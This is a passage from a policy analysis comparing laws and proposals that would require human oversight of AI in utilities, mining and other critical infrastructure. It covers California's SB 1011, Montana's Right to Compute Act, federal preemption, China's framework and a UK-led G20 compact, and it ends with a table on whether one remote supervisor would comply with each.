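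McNerney had meanwhile introduced SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities. Several unions sponsored it. The first version required a human to approve every output of a high-risk automated system, and a licensed engineer to approve engineering decisions. Utilities would have had to test each system for 18 months before using it.

The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warned that this could stop utilities from using automatic reclosers. These devices cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary. The rule could also have applied to valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. Waiting for a person to approve these actions would make people less safe.

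McNerney narrowed the bill in response, and the new version required the state's utilities commission to write standards for AI by 2028. An April draft came close to requiring real control because reviewers had to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and freedom to reject the AI system's output without being punished. The May version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), dropped those conditions but still required enough staff for "meaningful human review", with the commission deciding how many.

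The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the bill defined AI broadly enough to cover decades of ordinary utility software, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026). On 28 May 2026 McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file, and the full Senate never voted on it.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's act mainly protects the use of computers from government restrictions. Any state restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

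The first draft also required a company using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan for keeping the facility running without AI. The version the governor signed in April 2025 instead requires the company to write a reasonable risk management policy, which it may do after it starts using the system. The policy must take into account a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act doesn't appear to name a regulator or set a penalty for having no policy.

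None of this requires a human operator. The act might make a later operator mandate harder to defend in Montana, since a company could argue that requiring a person beside its AI system restricts its use of computers. The state would have a good defense if the rule prevented serious accidents, but it would need evidence that a less restrictive rule wouldn't work.

### When federal law overrides a state's rule

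States have limited power to add human-control rules in some of these industries. In 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down Washington State's rules on tanker crews' training and navigation watches because federal law already governed them. A state law requiring a human to supervise a ship's AI would probably fail for the same reason. Nuclear safety is also a federal matter. States have more freedom to regulate the electricity grid, where they may act to protect reliability as long as they don't contradict a federal reliability standard.

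In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order by itself can't cancel a state law. The proposed federal law was supposed to leave alone state governments' own use of AI, which would have protected SB 833 but not SB 1011. Congress doesn't appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026.

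### China and the United Kingdom

China doesn't appear to have a specific rule requiring humans to make decisions when energy or mining companies use AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) calls for AI to remain under human control, but it is guidance that doesn't legally bind mines or power companies. The binding requirements are in older laws for each sector, such as the rule that grid dispatchers must hold a certificate.

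On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate this agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

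The call is not legally binding. G20 agreements are usually political promises, so a compact would change what a plant must do only if governments then passed laws. Even Britain may not pass one soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. A promise to keep humans "in control" would also leave open whether someone must approve each action or only be able to switch the system off.

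### Whether one remote supervisor would be enough

| Law or proposal | Kind of mandate | Number or place | Enforcement | Would one remote supervisor comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Manual control, with a light credential rule | Neither | National authorities | Yes, if oversight is effective |
| SB 833, final version | Prior approval or periodic review, with training and a small staffing minimum | One designated employee per agency; no place | Self-assessment | Yes, while on watch |
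| SB 1011, final version | Human review, with a staffing minimum | The commission would set staffing; no place | Utilities commission for private companies | Only if the commission agreed |
| Montana's act | None of the five | Neither | No regulator named | Yes, and so would a facility with no supervisor |
| Chinese framework | None that binds | Neither | None | Yes, under the framework alone |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Neither | None | Yes, until governments legislate |

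None of these laws requires a supervisor at the facility, so they would not keep people on site if sector law stopped requiring it. The EU's law sets no fixed ratio of sites to supervisors, but it might still limit how many sites one person could watch, because a regulator could decide that someone responsible for 50 plants can't oversee them effectively.

### The case for such laws and the objections

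A law that regulates the software can apply even when nobody works at the site, unlike a duty that applies only when people are present. It can also cover the software and its overseer together.

Sharma and Pursiainen give a further reason to keep people involved. AI systems learn mostly from past data, and a major failure that spreads from one network to another may not resemble anything in that data. Stress and too much information also impair human judgement in a crisis, so they don't conclude that people always do better. Their argument supports requiring a prepared person to be available more than it supports requiring human approval of every routine action.

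Critics object that these laws duplicate sector rules. The first version of SB 1011, for example, gave utilities 24 hours to report certain incidents involving automated systems, although existing rules already required them to report some serious incidents within two working hours. The committee warned that the new rule might be weaker. The Commission avoids some duplication by leaving nuclear safety to nuclear law, but protection then depends on keeping the nuclear rules.

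The objection that such laws slow useful automation is strong when a human must approve every action, as the recloser example shows. It is much weaker against Article 14, which lets software act first as long as someone can understand and stop it. A grid company that already employs certified operators should be able to provide this oversight fairly cheaply.

If the EU repealed its certification rule for grid operators in 2030, a designated grid company using high-risk AI would still need a competent person who could stop the AI. That person could be in another country and might not need a certificate. If a member state stopped requiring its mines to have a manager, Annex III of the EU AI Act would not require anyone to take the manager's place.
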